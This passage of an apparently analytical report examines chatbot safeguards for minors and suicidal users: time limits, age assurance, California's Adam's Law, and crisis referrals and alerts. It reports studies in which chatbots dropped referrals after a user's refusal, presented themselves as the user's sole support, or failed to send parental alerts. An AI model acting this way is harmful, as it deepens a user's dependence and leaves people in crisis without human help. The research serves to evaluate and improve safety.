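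California's three-hour break reminder may not last. The version of Adam's Law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* predates the governor's signature and appears to drop the reminder from the relevant section of SB 243. If the signed law does the same, minors would have time limits instead of a notice they could dismiss.

### How far a three-hour trigger reaches

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that under 2% of teenage users had spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. Engadget's report does not give the period this figure covers. The figure suggests that few teenagers have sessions that long, but also that a reminder at three hours would never appear for at least 98% of them. Sessions may be longer on companion apps, since their main attraction is the relationship.

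Total use can be high without any long session. Six 40-minute sessions in a day add up to four hours, though each is well short of two or three hours. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports from Pew's survey that 16% of American teenagers use chatbots several times a day or almost constantly. That figure covers all chatbots and all purposes, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 2%, but it shows that heavy use spread across separate sessions is common enough to matter.

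How many users get a break reminder also depends heavily on when an interaction stops being "continuing", a word SB 243 does not define. If a ten-minute gap resets the clock, a user who pauses for dinner starts again from zero. More users will get a reminder if the clock keeps running through short gaps.

Counting time over the whole day would close part of this gap. With a three-hour daily total, the user with six 40-minute sessions would see a reminder 20 minutes into the fifth. A company can do this for anyone who is logged in, although it can't see the time they spend with other companies' chatbots. Reminders based on a daily total would reach more users who are dependent, but they would also annoy more people who have no problem, such as a student who spends four hours on coursework.

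Three hours is also long compared with a suicidal crisis. In Coppersmith and colleagues' study, periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. If a user opens the app when such a period begins, a three-hour reminder may well arrive after it has passed, so a timed reminder can't serve as a crisis safeguard, even if it helps with habits.

### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

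Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human and become attached anyway. Reminding these users gives them no new information, although laws requiring such reminders assume that people will be less likely to depend on a chatbot if they remember it isn't human.

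They also argue that a reminder could encourage the disclosures that build the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and they believe it won't judge them or tell the whole school, and confiding in someone tends to increase closeness. This is plausible, but the evidence concerns what people believe about chatbots in general. Whether a pop-up mid-conversation makes anyone confide more would need to be tested.

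The third concern is distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Telling an isolated user that their only confidant isn't human may make them feel more alone. In an interview in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that some vulnerable users might respond with suicidal thoughts tied to a wish to join the chatbot. One young person who died had expressed that wish in a final message. The message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death, and the researchers present the danger as a possibility in the most extreme cases.

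They would keep reminders but want research into their wording and timing, including when to pause them. They expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense. SB 243 and New York's rule both set a maximum interval between reminders, with no exception for pausing them when a user is in distress.

There is still a reasonable case for reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. The studies of attached users concern people who already know this, but other users may be confused, very young or losing touch with reality. Reminders are very easy to show, and a company that must keep showing them will find it harder to market its chatbot as a person. For a minor absorbed in a role-play, being interrupted may matter more than being told the chatbot isn't human.

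The wording affects who could benefit. A user who believes the chatbot is a conscious machine can agree that it isn't human and still believe it is conscious. Campos-Castillo quotes New York's law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which would contradict part of that belief, but the codified section does not contain those words. A plainer statement about feelings might inform deluded users better but hurt lonely ones more, so a trial would need to look at the two groups separately.

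The criticism of reminding users that a chatbot is not human largely doesn't apply to the break message in SB 243, because suggesting a walk or a call to a friend doesn't tell users that their companion is unreal. California combined the two messages in one notice. A cautious state could require the break message and hold back the reminder that the chatbot is not human until someone has tested it.

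### Trials of limits in gaming and social media

No trial of a chatbot reminder, turn cap or time limit appears to have measured self-harm. Trials in other media have come closer to testing limits themselves, and their results differ depending on who sets the limit.

Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, randomly assigned 143 American undergraduates either to carry on as usual or to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes per platform per day. After three weeks, loneliness and depression had fallen in the limited group compared with the others. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, this one assigned the amount of use at random, so the limit may well have caused the difference. But the students had volunteered, they knew which group they were in, and they were cutting back on social media rather than on a chatbot they confided in.

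Compulsory limits have a weaker record. In 2019, China restricted how long minors could play online games. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined about seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no evidence that it reduced heavy gaming in the segment of the industry they studied. The data covered accounts of all ages, so a fall among minors could have gone undetected, but a sharp fall in heavy play overall would have shown up. Young players may have used adults' accounts or moved to games that enforced the rule less strictly, and chatbot users have similar options.

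A voluntary limit probably helps some people who already want to cut down. A compulsory limit may mainly lead a teenager who regards the chatbot as their only friend to switch chatbots. Neither study included teenagers like this or examined self-harm.

### When a limit falls in the middle of a crisis

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a chatbot about a bad week for two hours and fifty minutes, then writes that they don't want to be alive. Ten minutes later, a break reminder appears or a hard limit ends the conversation.

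Morrin compares a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult, and the comparison applies at least as well to a session timer. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is often associated with worse outcomes. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement and any plans for further help. According to the article, none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. People who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay, and a crisis line connects the caller with a trained person.

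Keeping the conversation open also has risks. In the SIM-VAIL audit, chatbots' behaviour became more concerning with each exchange. By the time a session limit takes effect, the chatbot may have spent an hour agreeing with the user that nothing will improve. Ending the conversation could then help, provided the user has somewhere else to turn.

A developer could let the risk detector suspend the limit, but it will miss some users, who would be cut off just after disclosing something in words it did not recognise. Others would learn that distress gets them more time with the chatbot, which is a bad lesson for someone who already depends on it. A more careful design would end the companion character or role-play when time ran out but keep a plainer conversation open, with the same rules on methods and endorsement and a direct way to reach a person. The extra time need not be long, because many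 crises ease within a few hours.

A break reminder needs simpler safeguards than a session limit. When someone has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, "Time for a break?" sounds dismissive, and a notice that no human is listening may be worse. If the law requires a message at that moment, the company can still word it to meet the requirement and include where the user can find a person to talk to right away.

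## Age assurance

The strictest time limits on chatbots are for minors, so companies need to know which users are minors to apply them. Age assurance means any way of establishing or estimating a user's age. It does not interrupt any harm pathway by itself, but only determines which other safeguards users receive, or whether they can use the product at all. For example, a chatbot that has correctly identified a user as 15 can still agree that the user's family would be better off without them.

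An age check protects minors only through the safeguards it applies to them, so the two success rates multiply. Suppose a teen version prevents 80% of the harmful replies that the adult version would give, and the age check puts 90% of minors into the teen version. If the minors it misses face the same risks as the others, the combination prevents 72% of harmful replies to minors. If the teen version does nothing to reduce endorsement, even a perfect age check won't reduce it.

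### Four ways to judge a user's age

The simplest way to establish a user's age is to ask. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the data that companies can collect from children under 13, but it applies when a service has "actual knowledge" of a user's age. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, regulators and courts have in effect let services accept the age users give. Court documents cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) show that about 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts had a stated age under 18. The true number of minors is probably higher, since some will have claimed to be adults.

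Document checks give much better evidence of a birth date, but they shut out people without suitable papers and create sensitive records. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. The loss of privacy may be especially harmful here, because someone who wants to confide suicidal thoughts anonymously may not want to upload a passport first.

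Face estimation infers a user's age from a selfie. In October 2024 test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, the best algorithm for 13- to 16-year-olds was off by 1.88 years on average. An error of that size makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, though it hardly matters for a 40-year-old. Accuracy also varies with sex and region of birth.

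Age estimation lets fewer minors through when it includes a safety margin. In NIST's "Challenge 25" test, a person passes only if the algorithm estimates their age as 25 or older. The lowest false positive rate in May 2025 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. With this margin, adults who look younger than 25 have to prove their age in another way.

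The term "false positive" can mislead here because it can refer to opposite errors. NIST uses it when an algorithm estimates that a young person is older than they are. A company trying to identify minors may use it when its system flags an adult as a minor.

Most users don't have to provide a document or selfie when a company predicts age from behaviour, but the company has to analyse everyone's activity. ChatGPT's system may use general topics of conversation, times of use and the age of the account. Meta looks for clues such as birthday posts and mentions of school grades. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many teenagers the system misses.

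### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, and its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 10,000 minors and flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults.

Predictors usually give each account a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before it treats the user as a minor. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen at three thresholds.

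| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Share of flagged users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle flags 20,000 more minors and 36,000 more adults, or 1.8 adults per additional minor. Lowering it again to low flags only 7,000 more minors and another 90,000 adults, or about 13 adults per additional minor.

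The best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. A company can reasonably accept many mistaken flags if those people keep a useful product with extra protections. The same mistakes are much more harmful if people lose access, particularly for an adult who relied on the chatbot for support. A quick appeal reduces the harm, though each appeal may require a selfie or an ID.

### What OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta use

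OpenAI uses both the age a user declares and its own prediction of their age, and the prediction can override an adult date of birth. The prediction can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teen version. Their account stays active, and they can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops making predictions for that account, so a mistaken verification could persist.

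When OpenAI launched the system, it promised that adults wrongly treated as minors would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to its current help page, age verification is not available for every account, although adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has led the system to treat them as minors.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI introduced its own age-assurance system when it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. Adults soon complained that the system had flagged them. PiunikaWeb (2025) described a paying 18-year-old who was warned about losing chat, and another adult who could not find the verification page. These complaints illustrate how a mistaken flag can affect adult users, but they do not show how often such mistakes happened.

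Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and plans to sell its app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the original plan covered chat histories, metadata and risk scores for flagged users. After dozens of state attorneys general objected, Character.AI said that the buyer would not get under-18s' accounts or data. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a judge must still approve the sale and that a hearing is due on 7 December. The exclusion can only protect minors whom Character.AI recognises as minors, so the chats of a 16-year-old it mistook for an adult could still go to the buyer.

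Meta uses declared ages, AI analysis of profiles, and visual clues in photos and videos to assess users' ages. It says the visual analysis is not facial recognition because it does not identify the person. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) says that the company has placed millions of suspected teenagers in protected accounts. Anyone Meta suspects of misrepresenting their age to avoid the protections must show an ID or use Yoti's facial age estimation.

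Meta also applies age prediction to its chatbots. An update to its *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters while Meta built a new version. The pause applied to users who said they were teenagers and to those Meta suspected were teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant.

Outside auditors will soon examine Meta's age checks under an $18 billion settlement with 48 states and other US jurisdictions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reports that the settlement sets targets for the share of minors whom Meta mistakes for adults. Comparable figures for chatbot companies would make their claims much easier to judge.

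### Adam's Law, provision by provision

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, with public support from OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The law covers companion chatbots as SB 243 defines them, and that definition could include some general-purpose assistants. The table is based on the signed text on GovBuddy.

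| Section | Main requirements | Relevance to the harm pathways |
|---|---|---|
| 21811 | Determine users' ages, or apply the child protections to everyone | Decides who receives the protections |
| 21812(a)–(c) | Assess and reduce risks to children before launching or substantially changing a chatbot; publish a safety policy | Depends on the risks found |
| 21812(d)(1) | Refer children to crisis services; notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line when a threat is credible and imminent | Endorsement; contact with other people |
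| 21812(d)(2)–(4) | Usage reminders, periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, time limits, and memory and push notifications off by default | Mainly dependence |
| 21812(d)(5) | Reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm, discouraging children from confiding in adults, simulating romance, excessive flattery and other behaviour | Endorsement and dependence |
| 21812(d)(6)–(7) | Make controls easy to find, test them with families and let outsiders report incidents | Indirect |
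| 21812.5 | Notify a parent, if practicable, after learning that conversations led to a child's serious self-harm or death; keep the relevant records for at least three years | Acts after harm |
| 21813 | No sale of children's data; limits on advertising and manipulative design | Mainly privacy |
| 21814 | Independent audits from 2029, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Checks compliance |
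| 21815–21816 | A state complaints system, civil penalties and lawsuits by harmed children or their parents | Enforcement |

Under section 21811, a company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child protections, but it can then relax the default settings only for users it actually knows to be adults. A company that does check ages must first use the age bracket that an operating system or app store supplies under another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. If that fails, it must rely on a determination under the state's Health and Safety Code. Ortutay reports that Meta favours checks by app stores, but Google objects that these would not cover desktop computers or shared family devices.

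The default limits are one hour of continuous use and two hours a day across the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change them. A teenager who uses the chatbots in 40-minute sessions would reach the daily limit after the third. Infobae reports that Character.AI's users average 120 minutes a day, so a two-hour cap would affect many people if the company applied it to everyone.

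For a credible and imminent threat, the law requires the company to take at least one of two steps. It can notify a linked parent, unless this could seriously endanger the child, or it can provide direct access to a crisis line. Parents are therefore not always entitled to an alert when their child is in danger. The duty to notify them is stronger once the company knows that a conversation has led to serious self-harm.

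The list of chatbot behaviour that companies must try to prevent does not include giving information about self-harm methods. The law covers this less directly, through the ban on encouraging self-harm and the assessment of foreseeable physical harm. Separately, SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing self-harm content, and that protocol covers users of all ages.

SB 243's three-hour break reminder may end six months before the main protections for children begin on 1 July 2027. The amendment that removes the reminder has no start date of its own, and California laws without one usually take effect the following January. The duty to determine age also has no separate start date.

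Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* mentions a $1 million fine per child, but that figure refers to the wider package of 13 bills and does not appear in Adam's Law.

### Federal and foreign rules

COPPA governs data about children under 13 and does not regulate what a chatbot may write to a 15-year-old. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the following month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. States have moved faster; Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100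 state chatbot safety bills and warns of conflicting rules across states.

China uses both exclusion and modification. It bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, and it has a minors' mode. Australia has age limits on social media, but CBN cites reports that many teenagers still use the platforms. This suggests that a ban on minors using chatbots would be hard to enforce, although chatbots and social media differ.

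### Keeping minors out or giving them a different product

The best argument for excluding minors is that it doesn't depend on the chatbot's other safeguards working. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, asked senators for proper age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the same hearing that AI companions should not be available below a certain age. If a product's main attraction is a simulated relationship, removing the features that encourage dependence may leave very little of it. Testers also found serious failures in ChatGPT's teen version, so a version modified for teenagers can't be assumed safe.

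Supporters of modified products point out that teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and advice, and some get emotional support they might not seek elsewhere. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, partly because he thought it could amount to a ban. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for a future with AI by stopping them from using it. He later told reporters that children find ways around age gates and that laws should address the harmful features themselves. Ambrose also favours parental controls and targeted safeguards over bans.

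The choice between excluding teenagers and offering them a modified version depends heavily on how many would move to less protected services if excluded. In the earlier example of 100,000 minors, suppose the age check misses 10,000 under either policy. Of the other 90,000, suppose 30% move to an unprotected chatbot if the company excludes them, but only 5% do if it offers a modified version. Exclusion then leaves 37,000 minors using unprotected products, while modification leaves 14,500 using unprotected products and 85,500 using the modified version. Exclusion causes less harm overall only if the modified version carries more than about 26% of the risk of an unprotected one.

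These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from the conversations. If no excluded teenagers move elsewhere, exclusion always leads to less chatbot harm, so only its benefits can justify a modified product. Excluded teenagers also have a stronger reason to pass as adults, and those who succeed get the adult product without the teen protections.

The case for excluding teenagers is strongest for companion chatbots that simulate romance or friendship, because the relationship can create dependence. For general-purpose assistants, a modified version for teenagers seems better if independent tests show that its protections work, since exclusion would also cut them off from ordinary help. Meta's pause roughly followed this division by removing the characters and keeping the assistant. A company that ends a teenager's relationship with either kind of chatbot should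 give them notice and help them find a person to talk to.

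## Crisis referrals, alerts and other prompts toward human contact

Safeguards that point a user toward another person range from giving out a phone number to having the chatbot's company contact emergency services. These safeguards mainly address dependence, because they try to restore human contact that the chatbot may be replacing. They can also bring help in a crisis, whatever led to it. But a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still supply method information or agree that the user's life is hopeless.

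### What each option asks of the user

The table runs roughly from options that leave all the work to the user to options that leave none.

| Option | What the user has to do in the crisis | Who else finds out | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line number | Call or text a stranger | The crisis line, if the user contacts it | Most large chatbots |
| Help drafting a message | Choose a person and send the message | The person the user chooses | Conversation starters in ChatGPT |
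| Trusted contact | Nothing, if they named someone earlier | The contact and the company's reviewers | ChatGPT, for adults |
| Parental alert | Nothing, if the family linked accounts earlier | A parent and the company's reviewers | ChatGPT and Meta AI |
| Handover to a person | Agree to it, then talk | A crisis counsellor | Some chatbots let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat |
| Emergency services | Nothing | Responders, and often people nearby | In development at Meta |

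Prompts that require less effort from users also tend to give them less control over who finds out. A user can ignore a phone number but can't take back an alert sent to their mother. Handover to a person is a partial exception, because users can decline it, and those who accept still have to explain everything to a stranger.

Trusted contacts and parental alerts require effort before a crisis, when the user may be well enough to plan. These safeguards don't help people who never set them up.

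### How OpenAI and Meta involve other people

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature warns the user and suggests ways to approach the contact before it notifies anyone. Reviewers see the conversation only if ChatGPT has given this warning, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. In the notice, OpenAI asks the contact to check in and tells them they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. The notice also links to expert advice on sensitive conversations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

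The feature doesn't work in shared workspaces, such as those run by employers and universities. OpenAI warns users not to rely on it alone, because the contact may be asleep or out of reach.

Teenagers have a separate system. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a linked parent may receive an alert when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or behaviour that suggests disordered eating. The alert describes the type of concern but includes no transcript. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does so. The alerts also stop when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older, and it notifies both the user and the parent. Eligible adults can then set up Trusted Contact, a separate feature.

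Meta announced similar alerts for its assistant, Meta AI, in July 2026. They go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, initially in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. A dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta still alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary.

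Human review catches some of the detector's mistakes but limits how many users a company can cover. The hypothetical detector from the discussion of risk detection catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With a million enrolled users, it would produce about 11,300 flags a week. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 945 hours, or full-time work for 24 people. Flagging only the most explicit conversations would reduce the load but miss more users who only hint at what they mean. Meta ties its manual review to the period when it is still improving detection, so it may not keep reviewing every chat.

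Neither company's alerts go to the emergency services. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was working out when to contact them if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Meta is building the ability to contact emergency services about both adults and teenagers who use Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the year before it announced this work.

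### What chatbots do when the user says no

Most tests check whether a chatbot recommends help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when users turn that recommendation down. In September 2026, the researchers, from the University of Virginia and the University of California San Diego, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies.

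Each conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures that clinicians had helped write. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active suicidal thoughts and five an intention to act. The researchers used each disclosure ten times with each chatbot. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, often saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history, to see whether the chatbot would return to the disclosure unprompted.

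The researchers counted almost any suggestion of human contact as a referral, including advice to be near another person. By that standard, every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Almost all the first referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. A test limited to these measures would have shown hardly any difference between the chatbots.

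The chatbots differed widely after the first refusal. The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help. Out of a possible 10, it averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

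| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
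| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0% | 90.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

Measuring persistence alone would misrepresent several of these models. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and recommended help again in three-quarters of its conversations after the subject had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also dropped the referral quickly and almost never returned to it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

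Newer versions persisted less than older ones in all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues could compare. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. It fell very little in the Claude lines, where it was already close to zero, and slightly in the Gemini line, where it had been near the maximum. The researchers can't tell why persistence fell. Developers may have trained the models to respect a refusal, or to sound less repetitive. Although Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol persisted less than their predecessors, they returned to the referral more often after the change of subject. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, returned to it much less often than its predecessor (54.7% against 89.3%).

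The severity of the disclosure mattered less than the choice of chatbot. When the user had expressed an intention to act, chatbots kept referring them to help through 1.26 more refusals on average than after a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68.4% of conversations that began with intent and 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish.

The finding most relevant to dependence is that chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 first gave crisis line numbers for the United States and the United Kingdom. When the user said they preferred to keep talking to it, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, but it no longer mentioned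 anyone else. Many people would find that reply kind, but in giving it the chatbot also accepted the role of confidant to a user who had just turned down outside help.

The simulated user had no age or history and declined in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, hesitate or change their mind. The researchers tested the chatbots through APIs without system prompts, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. A language model coded the replies, and the researchers checked its coding against one person's judgement of 100 replies. The measure of persistence is more reliable than the subtler judgements about tone, because two separate models agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral.

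### Asking what makes help hard to accept

Gatekeeper training teaches people without clinical qualifications, such as teachers, to help someone who may be suicidal. In one well-known program, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), the gatekeeper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and connects them to it.

Gemini 3.7 Flash did the third step repeatedly but did little of the first, while the Claude models did the first and mostly dropped the third. Almost no chatbot tried the second. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. Most of the 8,818 came from the persistent chatbots, because the scripted user kept refusing, but none of the 17 chatbots asked about obstacles often. GLM 5.3 had the highest rate, asking in 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

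When a user won't call a crisis line, the chatbot can ask what makes calling difficult. Repeating the number doesn't solve the problem, and dropping the subject leaves the user with only the chatbot. If the user shares a bedroom and can't talk aloud, the chatbot can suggest a service that works by text. If the user is afraid that a call will end in hospital, it can explain what a counsellor is likely to ask, although it can't promise how any particular call will go.

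Other suicide prevention research offers some support for this approach. Zuromski and colleagues cite interventions that identified a person's obstacles to using crisis services and gave the person information about them. The results suggest that gently challenging people's reluctance can make them more likely to get help, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do this. Nepal and colleagues note that programs to promote help-seeking have, on average, changed attitudes but not behaviour.

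Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be about referrals. California's SB 243 requires them, but according to Nepal and colleagues, neither current laws nor evaluation frameworks specify what a chatbot should do after a user refuses one. Ten identical reminders are probably too many, and the user may learn to skip that part of the reply. A more promising approach would be to ask what is stopping the user, offer a different kind of help, keep checking on their safety and return to the subject later.

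### Why people with human support still choose a chatbot

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults about those obstacles. All had recently had mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

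Respondents most often turned to a chatbot instead of a person because they did not want to burden or worry anyone (62.4%). This was also the reason most often chosen as the most important, though by only 17.8%. The next most common reason was fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Practical barriers were less common, with 30.7% unable to afford professional support and 29.2% unable to get it soon enough. The questionnaire offered more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have widened the gap a little.

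Only 40.1% said that they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many participants had someone and held back to protect them. Advice to "talk to a friend" is then advice to do what they are avoiding. This is more worrying under the interpersonal theory of suicide, in which feeling like a burden is part of suicidal desire. But not wanting to worry a friend is a much milder and more ordinary feeling than believing that others would be better off without you, and the survey didn't measure that belief.

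Another 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and had nobody else to look after him if she were hospitalized. Giving her a crisis line number would not solve that problem, and connecting her directly to a counsellor might frighten her more.

The survey also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and partly wants to act on them. Their favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. They were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

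Varadarajan and colleagues scored each participant by subtracting their average rank for the three responses that offered resources or a handover from their average rank for the three that continued the conversation. Scores can run from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant tended to prefer resources and handover. The average was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk, such as active suicidal thoughts or a psychiatric admission.

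Preference for outside help therefore falls as risk rises, but +0.07 is close to indifference, not opposition. The score also combines handover with milder options such as showing a phone number, and people may choose differently in a real crisis. Still, the pattern is consistent with help negation, the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be less willing to seek help. A company that designed its safeguards around the average user's preferences could easily misjudge the users in most danger.

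### Whether people use the referrals they get

Referral counts do not measure how many people called. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. Nepal and colleagues note that, outside chatbots, only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and many patients miss follow-up appointments after emergency care for a suicidal crisis.

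*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the situation in question, because it surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Of these, 52.8% had never tried a helpline, and 60.4% said they were often or always likely to turn to a chatbot. Only AI users could take part, so the second figure is weak evidence about the public. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots had referred the adults in their qualitative research to a crisis line, but that none had used one and some found the referral distressing.

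The kind of referral may affect whether users seek human contact. In the November survey, participants whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, margin of error 0.66 to 1.86, where 1 means no association). Participants whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of reporting contact with a trusted person. These suggestions were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

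This doesn't prove that suggesting a friend works better, because people with good friends may have mentioned them to the chatbot, which then suggested them. Participants were also describing a year of conversations from memory. Still, the result is a good reason to test referrals that name a specific person in the user's life. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could help the user identify someone safe, draft a short request or practise a difficult sentence. A user who fears being a burden could first ask whether a friend has half an hour to talk, which is easier to send than a full disclosure.

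Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to study a fuller form of handover, the warm handoff, in which the chatbot arranges a live connection to a counsellor. Users then don't have to make contact themselves, which is the step at which many people seem to stop. The researchers work at Crisis Text Line, which could receive such handovers, but they acknowledge that a counsellor may not be free and that it is unclear who is responsible if the connection fails. Companies already hold data on how often users click on a crisis resource. Publishing it would be an easy first step, though a click doesn't guarantee a conversation.

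### The October test of ChatGPT for Teens

The October 2026 assessment that rated ChatGPT's teen version an unacceptable risk tested alerts and referrals separately. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes both.

To check the alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, one suicidal, one self-injuring and two with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted between five minutes and an hour. All the conversations contained explicit disclosures, but no parent's account received an alert.

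Longer testing on two other linked accounts produced four alerts. The first account sent 990 prompts over several weeks before the teen version launched and triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. The second account sent 450 prompts after the launch and also triggered two, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. None of the alerts after the launch gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT didn't repeat them as the disclosures continued.

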